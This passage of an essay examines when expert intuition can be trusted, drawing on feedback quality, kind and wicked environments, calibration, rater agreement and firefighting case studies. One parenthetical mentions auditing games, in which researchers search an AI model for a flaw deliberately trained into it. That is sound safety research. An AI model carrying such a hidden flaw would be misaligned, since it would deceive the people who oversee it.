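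*n* = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two percentages.

| Cue is right | Cases needed | At one case a week | At two cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | about 190 | almost 4 years | about 97 years |
| 70% | about 47 | 47 weeks | about 24 years |
| 80% | about 20 | 20 weeks | 10 years |
| 90% | about 10 | 10 weeks | 5 years |

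These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. With so few cases, the formula is also a little too low for the strongest cue, where an exact calculation gives 12. Nobody keeps an accurate mental tally of 190 infants over four years, so the figures fit Kahneman and Klein's view that people find strong cues by themselves but need statistics to pick up weak ones.

The calculation assumes that the nurse always learns the truth. If one diagnosis in five is wrong at random, a cue that is right 60 per cent of the time will seem right only 56 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), so she will need about 540 cases. The calculation also assumes that she is watching only one cue. If she watches 20 useless ones, on average one of them will pass the test by luck. But she rarely has to start from nothing, because she can learn which signs to look for from a colleague or a textbook.

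### Rare events

Far fewer than half of infants have an infection. If one in 100 is infected, a nurse has to look after 1,000 infants on average to see ten infections. A colleague who never suspects infection would be right 99 per cent of the time, so a good overall record is weak evidence that somebody can spot the rare case.

Long experience without an accident is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose the floor collapses in one of every 100 fires of a certain kind. A commander who has been to 300 such fires still has about a 5 per cent chance of never having seen a collapse (0.99^300). A crew that skips a safety check which matters one time in 100 has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 jobs unharmed. After each job they get prompt and accurate feedback that nothing went wrong, and they may well conclude that the check is a waste of time.

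Experts may never encounter the rarest events in their whole careers. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Such a building may give valid warning signs before it fails, but the firefighters have had no opportunity to learn them.

### When the judge sees only some of the outcomes

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth showed that people's own decisions can distort the feedback they receive, even in fairly simple tasks. In the standard example, a manager learns how the people he hired perform but not how the people he rejected would have performed.

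Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 800 of them would do well. A manager whose judgment is no better than chance will hire about 80 people who succeed and 20 who fail. He sees his choices turn out right about four times out of five, but he never finds out that about 720 of the 900 people he rejected, the same proportion, would also have succeeded.

The table compares him with two other imaginary managers.

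| Manager | Share of all applicants who would succeed | Successes among 100 hired | Share of rejected applicants who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 80% | 80 | 80% |
| Worse than chance | 80% | 70 | 81% |
| Skilled | 20% | 40 | 18% |

The skilled manager's hires succeed twice as often as the average applicant would, yet most of them fail. The manager who chooses worse than chance sees 70 out of 100 hires succeed. If the managers judge themselves only by their hires, the wrong ones will feel good about their intuition. To judge themselves properly, they would need the figures in the last column, which none of them can see.

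To estimate how often rejected applicants would have succeeded, a manager could hire some applicants he would normally reject. This is expensive and requires many hires. If his usual choices succeed 90 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent, he would need about 200 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. He would also have to look for information that could prove him wrong, which people tended not to do in experiments cited by Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) in *Behavioral Decision Theory*.

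Shopkeepers have a similar problem because sales figures leave out customers who find the shelf empty. Suppose demand for a coat is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 a month, and a shop stocks 100. It will sell 80, 100 or 100, an average of about 93. If the manager then orders 93, she can sell at most 93, and her next estimate will be lower still. Larrick and Feiler report an experiment of this kind in which people underestimated demand even though they had learned the basics of managing stock and had a financial incentive to be accurate.

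People also stop collecting feedback after a bad experience, which is known as the "hot stove" effect. A manager tries a new process, gets a poor result and drops it. If the poor result was bad luck, he will never find out. If good luck had made the process look better than it was, he would have kept using it and soon discovered its real quality. Experience is therefore better at correcting overly favorable impressions than overly unfavorable ones.

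### The typhoid physician

Sometimes experts cause the outcomes they predict. The medical writer Lewis Thomas told the story of a physician in a New York hospital in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its earliest stages. The physician believed he could detect the disease by feeling the tongue, so he went round the ward feeling patients' tongues and announcing who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

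This physician had many cases, and his feedback was fairly prompt and quite unequivocal, so those two qualities can't be enough to teach good intuitions. Making the prediction must also not affect the outcome. He could have discovered the problem by making his forecasts from across the room, or by feeling the tongues of some patients he thought were safe. More cases of the same kind would only have made him more confident and killed more people.

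In a more ordinary example from Hogarth, you smile at an acquaintance, she smiles back, and you sense that she likes you. If you had not smiled, she might not have either, and you would have sensed that she liked you less. In hiring, a manager may give the best mentors to the people he picks. Suppose he has no skill at picking, and 20 of his 100 hires would have failed without help. If the mentors rescue half of those 20, he sees 90 successes, although only 80 of 100 average applicants would have succeeded without help.

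### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth used the typhoid story in a 2001 book to introduce the distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get plenty of accurate feedback linking outcomes to their judgments or actions, while in a wicked one the feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later redefined "kind" and "wicked". It distinguishes the setting where a person learns from the target setting, where the person uses what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. The paper illustrates the possible relations between the settings with the example of a manager who uses a test to choose employees.

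| How the settings compare | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| They differ only by chance | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| The learning setting lacks some of the target cases | Nobody hired low scorers, so the manager never saw them work | Wicked |
| The target lacks some of the cases in the learning setting | The best candidates no longer apply, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
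| They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | New employees got special treatment that improved their work | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager goes by looks, which have no bearing on performance | Wicked |

The two definitions can classify the same environment differently. A manager may have had years of complete and accurate feedback before the local university lowered its standards and the pool of applicants changed. By the 2001 definition she learned in a kind environment, but by the 2015 definition it is wicked, because her experience no longer fits the current applicants. The newer definition also covers cues that were never valid, such as looks, which Kahneman and Klein would treat as a failure of their first condition. It is more useful for deciding whether to trust an intuition now, since good past feedback doesn't help if the task has changed. But a changing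 environment can still be kind if the changes follow a pattern that people can learn, as the seasons do.

The 2015 definition also separates errors that more experience can correct from errors that it can't. If feedback is right on average but noisy, a person can make up for the noise by seeing more cases, as the nurse could with 540 infants. If feedback leaves out everyone who was rejected, later cases are as misleading as the first. Hogarth and colleagues warn that the mismatch is often partly systematic, in which case larger samples might not help.

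People usually assume that the future will be like the cases they have seen. Hogarth and colleagues think there are good reasons for this habit. It takes little effort, a rough answer is often enough, and even a person who knows that some cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them. For example, the manager knows he rejected 900 people but not how they would have done.

Hogarth and colleagues overstate the case when they call a kind environment "a necessary condition for accurate judgments". They themselves accept that kindness is a matter of degree, and that predictions may be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. The shop manager's estimate of 93 coats is biased but still much better than a guess. In a wicked environment, though, there is no assurance that practice will improve the estimate.

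### Learning with the wrong theory

Good feedback doesn't guarantee learning either. People often ignore how common something is to begin with, an error called base-rate neglect. Suppose 10 infants in 1,000 have an infection, and a test correctly flags nine of them but also flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Of the 108 infants who test positive, nine are infected, so a positive result means about an 8 per cent chance of infection. Someone who neglects the base rate will put that chance far higher, because the test is right nine times out of ten.

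Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020), in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied whether feedback corrects base-rate neglect. In the laboratory, they gave people a simple problem in which new information should change an initial estimate. Most of the main group began by neglecting the base rate. A comparison group could learn from feedback in much the same way, but faced a version of the problem in which this mistake was impossible. The main group learned slowly and only in part, even after 200 rounds of feedback.

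This counts against the idea that people simply absorb whatever their experience contains. The people in the main group already had a theory of how to answer, which may have kept them from noticing how often it gave the wrong answer. Einhorn and Hogarth observed in 1981 that people with a firm belief about causes sometimes hold it more strongly after seeing evidence against it.

Kahneman and Klein are more optimistic. They expect talented people to develop skill eventually if the cues are valid and the feedback is good. The experiment doesn't refute them, because 200 rounds is very little compared with a career. But it is more than the 190 cases in the calculation above, which suggests that a person who starts with the wrong idea may need far more experience than a statistician would.

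### Practice without the real event

People don't have to learn everything from their own cases. Larrick and Feiler give the example of poisonous mushrooms, which people can avoid without trial and error because someone else once ate them. Medical students likewise learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone. Beginners could use the nurses' signs of infection once researchers had written them down. But shared knowledge can be wrong for a long time. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, and each generation taught the next to do it.

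Learners who have read about a cue still need practice to spot it in a few seconds. Ordinary repetition helps less and less, because people stop improving once the work no longer challenges them. A tennis player who spends 10,000 hours beating beginners will not become a master. The psychologist Anders Ericsson recommends "deliberate practice", which means consciously working on a specific, unfamiliar task that will matter later, such as playing a new shot or recognising the symptoms of a new disease. People who combine this practice with quick, accurate feedback are deliberately creating a kind environment.

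Simulators go further by making rare events common. A pilot may never lose an engine in flight, but an instructor can fail one ten times in an afternoon, and nobody dies if the pilot gets it wrong. Larrick and Feiler compare the ideal learning environment to a video game, where the rules are regular, the feedback is immediate and failure costs so little that players try things out. (Auditing games, in which researchers search an AI model for a flaw that colleagues deliberately trained into it, use the same idea.)

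Hogarth and Soyer tested a simpler kind of simulation in 2011. They gave people probability problems that most people get wrong and let them watch the outcomes one after another. In the infection example, people would see a series of positive tests and whether each infant was really infected. Hogarth and colleagues report that people's answers were then quite accurate, and that people were confident in them. Esponda and colleagues also gave people repeated outcomes, but their results were much less encouraging. One possible reason for the difference is that people who just watch and count outcomes don't need a theory, while those who have already committed to an answer may pay less attention to what happens.

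A simulator is a kind learning environment only to the extent that it matches the real task. In the 2015 paper's terms, the simulator is the learning setting and the cockpit is the target. If the designers don't know that a certain part can fail, no pilot will practise for that failure, and hours of accurate feedback on other failures may leave the crew feeling better prepared than they are. Simulators therefore work best for events that an individual rarely encounters but the profession already understands.

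Fire commanders also learn from fires they never attended. Kahneman and Klein say that an experienced commander has probably imagined many more fires than he has fought, during years of thinking and talking about the job. Imagining a fire can make a response come to mind faster, but it can't show him that his beliefs about fire are wrong. A colleague's story is better for this because it includes real events. But people tell stories about striking incidents, so a commander who learns from them hears about an unrepresentative sample of fires, much like the manager who sees only the people he hired.

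A review after an incident can fill some of these gaps. The crew that went in by the back door can tell the commander what he couldn't see from the street, and an inspection the next day may show how close the roof came to falling. A lucky escape that would otherwise count as a success then becomes a warning. A review works only if somebody can establish what happened; otherwise, the group may settle on the explanation its most senior member finds plausible.

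Klein's ShadowBox training uses experts' opinions instead of outcomes as feedback. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points, where they rank the possible actions or pieces of information. They then compare their rankings and reasons with those of a panel of experts who worked through the same scenario. This gives trainees quick, clear feedback on situations where nobody can say for certain what the right decision was, and they don't need an expert in the room.

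However, a trainee's score in such an exercise measures only agreement with the panel. If the panel consists of fire commanders who have learned from hundreds of real fires, a trainee who comes to think like them has probably improved. But trainees scored against a panel of the typhoid physician's admirers would learn his mistaken method of diagnosing typhoid by feeling tongues.

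## Why confidence does not show which intuitions are sound

The physician who spread typhoid was as sure of his diagnoses as a good nurse is when judging that an infant is sick. Kahneman and Klein agree that "no subjective marker" distinguishes unskilled intuitions from skilled ones, so people cannot learn to recognize and ignore the unskilled ones by how they feel.

### One answer, with no label

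When an experienced nurse recognises an infection, a single answer comes to her mind, and she often can't say where it came from. The same thing happens to people who have no skill at the task. For example, suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, people immediately think of ten cents. Anyone can add up the prices and find that the right answer is five cents, yet about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get it wrong, as do up to 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones.

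People are also poor at telling what influenced their answers. If a researcher first asks one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people in that group think of Mercedes and BMWs. If the question for a second group mentions $30,000 instead, they think of Volkswagens. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' later estimates of the average price to differ by as much as $35,000. People in both groups have some confidence in their estimates and deny that the first number affected them.

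Kahneman's term for unknowingly answering an easier question than the one asked is attribute substitution. People do this with Julie, the student who read fluently at four, when they guess a grade average as impressive as her early reading. A statistician would instead calculate

best guess = average grade + *r* · *z* · *s*

where *z* is how far Julie's reading was above average (in standard deviations), *s* is the standard deviation of grades, and *r* is the correlation between early reading and later grades. Suppose that the average grade is 3.0, *s* is 0.4 and Julie was two standard deviations ahead. Matching her grades to her reading gives 3.8. If *r* is only 0.2, the best guess is 3.16.

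With a correlation that low, the grades of students who read as early as Julie vary almost as much as everybody else's (a standard deviation of 0.39 instead of 0.40). Someone who has heard about her reading therefore knows hardly more about her grades than about any other student's. They feel that they know more because they have a clear answer to the easier question and are confident in it.

### The officer candidates

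In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) describes one of the tests he used in the 1950s to assess soldiers for officer training. Eight men who didn't know one another had to carry a long log to a six-foot wall and get everyone to the other side. If the log or any of the men touched the wall, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who gave up, and who shouted at a comrade for spoiling the attempt. They felt they were seeing each man's true nature and found it easy to make predictions such as "He will be a star."

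Every few months, reports from the officer school showed that these forecasts were barely better than blind guesses, but the two psychologists felt just as certain about the next group. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity and compared it to a visual illusion, which stays convincing even when the viewer knows it is false.

Kahneman tells this story from memory and gives no figure for the correlation. The school could also report only on the men it had admitted, which tends to make forecasts look less accurate than they are. If the psychologists had passed the better half of the candidates, a true correlation of 0.5 between their grades and later performance would have shrunk to about 0.33 among those men (assuming normally distributed scores). But 0.33 is not negligible, so selection probably doesn't fully explain the result. The illusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because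 Kahneman accepted that his forecasts in general were nearly worthless and still believed each one.

He thinks confidence is a feeling that depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. He and his colleague were completely confident when their various observations of a soldier fitted together. However, observations can fit together because they are repeating the same information. Suppose that two observations each have a correlation *r* with later performance and a correlation *ρ* with each other. The best combination of the two then has a correlation with performance of

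√(2*r*² / (1 + *ρ*))

Suppose two observations each correlate with the outcome at *r* = 0.4. If they are uncorrelated with each other, combining them raises the correlation to 0.57. If they nearly always agree (*ρ* = 0.9), combining them raises it only to 0.41, so the second observation adds almost nothing. Yet observers tend to feel surer when two observations agree than when they often conflict, because agreement makes a more coherent picture. The soldiers' behaviour at the wall all came from the same hour, and accidents such as who stood nearest the wall could affect all of it.

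Kahneman later found the same confidence at a firm of investment advisers. He ranked about 25 advisers by their results in each of eight years and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of years. The 28 correlations averaged 0.01. If the rankings were pure luck, the average would usually fall within about 0.08 of zero, so any lasting differences in skill must have been small. The firm had based bonuses largely on these results. Its executives didn't dispute the finding, but Kahneman is sure they carried on as before. One of them told him, a little defensively, that nobody could take away what he had achieved for the firm.

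A correlation of zero shows only that the advisers did not differ much in skill, so the bonuses were rewarding luck whether they were all good or all bad. Twenty-five equally brilliant advisers would have produced the same figure, but it is unlikely that they were all brilliant, since Kahneman reports that at least two-thirds of professionally managed mutual funds do worse than the market in any given year.

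### Skilled at one task and not the next

Many professionals are skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking "hard" data, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will do well commercially, but not whether its shares are underpriced.

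The analyst can easily miss the difference between these last two tasks because she uses the same knowledge of the company for both and can talk about both with equal fluency. She may also answer one question in place of the other. If she is asked whether the shares are cheap and thinks about whether the company is good, she will have a well-founded answer to the wrong question, since the shares of an excellent company can cost too much.

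Her clients have the same difficulty. They have seen her be right about the company many times, and a question about its shares seems similar to them. They can't see the difference in her overall record either. Suppose she gets 80 per cent of 90 questions on companies right and 50 per cent of ten questions on shares. Her total is 77 out of 100, the same as that of a colleague who is right 77 per cent of the time on both. Clients could distinguish the two only by scoring each kind of question separately, and ten cases are too few for a reliable score.

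Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that experts "don't know exactly where the boundaries of their expertise are." Experts can often sense that a situation is abnormal, but Kahneman and Klein think people are much worse at detecting patterns in their own minds that would show what a judgment is based on.

### Forecasters and physicians

Some groups of experts have confidence that matches their accuracy. Researchers call this calibration. To measure it, they take all the times someone gave, for example, a 90 per cent chance, and count how often the event happened.

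The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes an often-repeated comparison from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When weather forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance of rain the next day, it rained almost 90 per cent of the time. When doctors in a separate study put the chance of pneumonia at 90 per cent, only about 15 per cent of the patients had it. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome. The average penalty would be about 0.09 for the forecasters and 0.69 for the doctors. Someone who always said 50 per cent would average 0.25, much better than the doctors.

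Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reproduces the summary of a 1981 review that found weather forecasters "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years' experience of estimating probabilities. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* adds expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers to the groups with little or no overconfidence. All these groups get regular feedback on their judgments. The textbook describes overconfidence as prevalent among most other people.

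The comparison between forecasters and doctors is not entirely fair. Forecasters put a number on their uncertainty every day, while most doctors seldom do. A doctor may also exaggerate the chance of pneumonia because missing it would be worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Forecasters can also be well calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who said "30 per cent" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would tell people nothing useful. The doctors might have been quite good at picking out the patients most likely to have pneumonia, even though their percentages were far too high.

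Klein thinks the experts he has studied are less prone to overconfidence than the ones who interest Kahneman. He observes that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist giving opinions outside their competence. A structural engineer, for instance, knows when to send a client to a chemical engineer. Klein attributes this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, including personal risk.

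The calibration studies support him about feedback but not about personal risk. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated people studied, though they are in no danger when they are wrong about tomorrow's rain. Private investors lose their own money when they are wrong. The finance professor Terry Odean examined seven years of trades in 10,000 of their brokerage accounts. When investors sold one share and soon bought another, the share they sold did better over the following year by an average of 3.3 percentage points. These investors bore the risk of their errors, but prices move for so many reasons that a loss is weak evidence of a bad decision.

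Klein also claims that such experts know where their competence ends, but the studies tested forecasters on forecasting, their ordinary work. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated about rain but overconfident about hail. Testing the claim would require measuring calibration separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, or counting how often experts decline questions they are likely to get wrong. Kahneman and Klein give no such figures.

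### Agreement when nobody knows the answer

Nobody can measure calibration without outcomes, and in some fields outcomes arrive late or never. Researchers can still check whether experts agree with one another. Suppose two doctors each answer yes or no for the same 100 patients and disagree about 30 of them. One doctor must be wrong about each of those 30, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes in 200 answers, an average error rate of at least 15 per cent. If they agree about all 100, however, their error rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

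Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence that they are right if they have influenced one another. Kahneman gives the example of people guessing how many coins are in a jar. The average becomes more accurate as more people guess separately, but people who hear each other's guesses tend to make the same mistake. He therefore recommends that people write down their conclusions before they meet to discuss them.

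Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, checked agreement among psychiatrists judging the safety of AI systems. They wrote messages like those people with mental health problems might send, and had four AI models reply. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and practising together, then rated 360 replies from one to five on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

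Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all raters give the same marks and close to 0 if their marks have almost nothing in common. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Agreement on the eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Across all factors it was 0.27, meaning that only about 27 per cent of the variation in marks came from differences between the replies. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies to suicidal messages than about replies concerning attention deficit disorder, where a mistake would usually matter less.

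Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply set out what an AI can and can't do for the user. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a two, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a four. In interviews afterwards, the strict rater said a high mark required the AI to remind users that it was an AI, not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested getting professional help.

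The psychiatrists defined good boundaries differently, so their low agreement doesn't show carelessness or lack of skill. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the marks would produce a compromise that matches no psychiatrist's real judgment. They are right about this factor, though three raters are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. But if a developer used these marks to decide whether a model was safe, the result would depend heavily on which psychiatrist had done the rating. The messages were invented, so no patient's later health could show whose standard was better.

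Even where the psychiatrists agreed with themselves, they may not have been judging what the scale was meant to measure. Their ratings of how severe the harm from a reply could be had a correlation of 0.91 with their ratings of how likely it was. Jafari and colleagues suspect that the raters formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both, which would be another case of attribute substitution. But severity and likelihood may really go together in these replies.

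### Asking the same expert twice

A researcher can also show an expert the same cases twice, far enough apart that she doesn't remember her first answers. If her two sets of ratings differ at random and have a correlation of only 0.5 with each other, then according to measurement theory their correlation with the truth can't be higher than about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). But a high correlation between the two sets doesn't show that she is accurate, because she may have made the same mistakes both times.

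The stuck thermometer fails because it can't distinguish a feverish patient from a healthy one. *Empirical assessment of expertise* proposed an index that requires both abilities. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index is

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a person's ratings differ between cases. The usual measure is the variance of the cases' average ratings, multiplied by the number of times the person rated each case. Inconsistency is how much the ratings differ when the person rates the same case again, and the usual measure is the variance of the ratings within each case, averaged across cases. The table gives an invented example in which two nurses each rate the risk to three infants twice, from 0 to 100.

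| | First nurse | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Infant A | 20, 30 | 20, 50 |
| Infant B | 45, 55 | 65, 35 |
| Infant C | 70, 80 | 50, 80 |
| Discrimination | 1,250 | 450 |
| Inconsistency | 50 | 450 |
| CWS index | 25 | 1 |

The second nurse's ratings of the same infant vary as much as her ratings of different infants, and someone writing down random numbers would typically score about the same. Her ratings don't reliably reflect whatever she knows about infections. The first nurse consistently tells the infants apart, but the table would look the same if she were rating them by the first letter of their surnames. A high score therefore shows that a person is responding consistently to something, which may have nothing to do with the infants' health.

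The paper that introduced the index used it in two studies to distinguish experts from non-experts. On tasks with known answers, such as mental arithmetic and golf putting, people with higher scores tend to be more accurate, though the relationship is only moderate.

In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various flying situations involving weather. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and pilots with more flying experience did not score higher. The scores may have failed to reflect the pilots' skill, or pilots may not learn from flying how to judge this kind of risk from a written description. We can't tell which without knowing how dangerous the situations really were.

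### The premortem

If people can't tell by feel which of their intuitions are bad, they need some other reason to examine the ones they feel sure about. Klein's premortem gives a project team such a reason. After the team goes over its plan, a facilitator asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed disastrously and gives them two minutes to write down why. The facilitator then goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader.

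Klein believes that asking what might go wrong is less effective than a premortem because people who have committed to a plan gradually stop voicing their doubts. In a premortem, they show how clever they are by finding a problem nobody else has thought of. The method also draws on prospective hindsight. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington for the idea that people can think of more criticisms when told an outcome is certain.

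This supports one step of the argument, that a premortem produces a longer list of objections. It doesn't show that the list includes the problems that would have made the project fail, or that the team makes a better decision after reading it. Kahneman calls the method "low-cost, high-payoff", but he is only guessing that it will lead teams to make useful changes to a plan and rarely to abandon it.

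He also says that executives love the premortem, although they resist most of his other suggestions because they don't want anyone to question their judgment. The premortem may therefore be popular partly because it seldom stops a plan the leader favours. Still, it takes only a few minutes, so it doesn't need to help often to be worth using.

A premortem can reveal only problems that someone in the room can imagine. It would have saved lives on the typhoid physician's ward only if a colleague had thought that his unwashed hands might be spreading the disease.

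## What experts do when the situation is new

Some dangers would never come up in a premortem, because nobody in the room has met anything like them. Kahneman and Klein regard chess as one of the few activities in which a master never faces a new kind of challenge. Doctors and fire commanders encounter diseases they have never diagnosed and fires unlike any they have fought. If intuition is recognition, it should be weakest in unfamiliar situations, because the expert has nothing in memory to match. But few situations are new in every respect, so it matters which parts are new.

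### Three kinds of novelty

Sometimes a situation is new only in how it combines familiar parts. One chief in the fireground study had never fought a tanker fire when he found a truck full of jet fuel burning on its side on a highway ramp. He saw that the tank had split lengthwise, which made an explosion less likely than if it had broken in half. He called for foam, asked the police to stop traffic, and kept his crews back until they had set up streams of water to protect themselves. He could have learned all of this at other fires. The lieutenant at the overpass had also never put a ladder belt on a victim, but he knew how the belt fastened.

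An expert who knows each part of a situation may not foresee how the parts will affect one another. Burning fuel from the tanker ran into the sewers, and a storm drain exploded behind the chief. At a chemical plant, another commander had to smother a fire with foam and cool nearby tanks with water to keep them from exploding. The water would have diluted the foam, so he cooled the tanks first, judged from the steam and heat waves when they were safe, and then switched to foam. That worked, but liquid running off the site seeped into a neighbouring basement and created a new hazard. Both commanders recognised the new problem when they saw it and called for more help.

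Sometimes a familiar cue means something different in a new situation, as some signs of infection do in newborns. A nurse who moves from an adult ward may mistake a sick infant for a healthy one. Her years with adults make her judge faster and more confidently, but not more accurately, and she has no reason to doubt herself unless she notices something else that doesn't fit.

The hardest case is a process that nobody has seen before, such as the failure of a burning skyscraper whose supports have lost their heat shielding. Firefighters can still read the smoke and search a floor, but they might think they have more time than they do because their experience comes from sound buildings. Kahneman and Klein mention the case only in passing, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how firefighters respond.

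### A week at the pumping station

Klein and colleagues had picked difficult incidents, but one was far outside the officers' experience. On Christmas Eve, an oil tank ruptured at a pumping station and caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. The wind chill was 40 below zero, and the site had no hydrants. Six small-town fire companies had to work out on the spot how to cooperate, and most of the men wore masks against the cold, so they couldn't easily tell who was in command.

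The table compares how the officers made decisions there and at the other incidents.

| How the officer chose | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation as typical | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared two or more options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Constructed a new option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |
| All | 22 | 134 |

Nine of the 22 decisions at the pumping station took more than five minutes, while none of the 134 at the other incidents did. The pumping station fire lasted a week, which may have given officers more time to think. Klein and colleagues put 19 of the 22 decisions there at the two lowest levels of time pressure, compared with 42 of the 134 elsewhere. But the extra time can't explain most of the difference in how officers made decisions. Even at those two levels, they relied on recognition for 35 of 42 decisions at the other incidents (83 per cent)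 and only eight of 19 at the pumping station (42 per cent).

The effect of working in a group is harder to rule out. Officers at the pumping station almost always compared options together, and people who have to agree on a plan need to discuss alternatives. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons may reflect this need more than how any individual was thinking. With only one such fire in the study, nobody can separate the two explanations.

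Even in this fire, the officers faced some problems they knew how to handle. A captain saw oil creeping along a ditch towards railway cars and a chemical plant. He sent volunteers to find how far it had got. It was 30 feet from the railway, and he had them dam the ditch with salt and gravel.

They had no such ready answer for a second tank, which held 96,000 barrels and was burning around the rim of its floating roof. "Our heads were like stone," one commander recalled. They sprayed foam from a ladder truck on the road, but they were too far away and the wind broke up the foam. They had machine shops make steel pipes to hook over the edge of the tank, but the heat seemed to burn the foam off. Then they collected foam from several suppliers and found that some kinds couldn't be used together.

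The pipeline company sent in experts from a subsidiary. They climbed the tank, which the officers had refused to do because of the danger, but they failed too, after their truck ran short of fuel and then froze. Finally, two specialists from another firm arrived at four in the morning, looked the fire over and knew at once what equipment to order and how to use it. The crews put the fires out over the following days with much more foam, larger hoses and a 3,700-foot water line from a company's pond.

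The fire was new to the officers but not to everyone. Asking for outside help was probably the most useful thing they did, and Klein and colleagues attribute the success largely to the consultants. But the officers couldn't tell in advance which outsiders had the right experience, since the team that failed had also come as experts. The story comes from local officers who disliked that team and may have judged it harshly. Experienced outside help isn't available when a process is new to the whole profession.

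### Hot and quiet

An expert can notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is. One captain in the fireground study led a crew into a burning house, found flames towards the back and sprayed them with water. The flames kept returning, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't," he told the interviewers. He had no idea why, but he ordered his men out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement.

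The captain attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues explain it by a mismatch between this fire and the pattern of heat, noise and response to water that an experienced officer knows from most fires. There were only three such mismatches among the study's 127 decisions based on recognition.

This story appears twice in the report, and the versions differ. In the main text, the crew had been outside for less than a minute when the floor fell. In the fuller account in the appendix, the captain was still inside because his men thought a colleague was missing, and he escaped through a window. He was recalling a fire from ten years earlier, and he may have remembered the warning signs more clearly after learning what they meant. But in both versions he gave the order before the collapse and without knowing the cause.

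He didn't need to know the cause, because leaving protects a crew from almost anything that can go wrong inside a house. Let *p* be the chance that staying would be disastrous, *L* the loss that leaving would then prevent, and *c* the cost of abandoning a house that was safe after all. Leaving is the better choice if

*p* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If *L* is 99 times as large as *c*, the captain should leave once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 per cent. A vague feeling that something is wrong can easily justify putting the chance above that.

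The officers at the pumping station could also retreat, and they did when the first tank began to boil up while they were spraying the second. The first tank never burst, so nobody was hurt, though they lost some time and foam. Retreating kept them safe but couldn't put the fire out. They had known from the first night that the fire was abnormal, but they needed days to work out what to do about it.

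Kahneman and Klein count the ability to spot an anomaly as a sign of real expertise. They give the example of physicians who sense that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. This plausibly takes experience, because a person must know what is normal to notice a departure from it. A beginner, for example, probably can't tell when a burning room is unusually hot. But experience with the wrong cases can hide an anomaly, as it does for the nurse from the adult ward, to whom the sick infant looks normal by the standard she has learned.

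Kahneman and Klein's evidence consists of descriptions of how doctors think, without figures on how often doctors are right. As with the nurses' cues, a fair test would also have to count false alarms, because a commander who pulled his crew out of every hot room would never be caught by a collapsing floor but would save very few houses. The fireground study recorded one captain who left in time, so it can't show how often officers leave for no good reason or stay when they should have left.

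### Making the evidence fit

Experts also miss anomalies that are in plain sight. Klein has tried to explain this with the data/frame model, a theory of how people make sense of events, which Sieck, Klein and colleagues describe in *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army. A frame is whatever a person uses to organise what they observe, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis. A few observations bring a frame to mind, and the person then uses it to decide what else to look for and what to ignore. When something doesn't fit, they may change the frame, but may also reinterpret the observation so that it fits.

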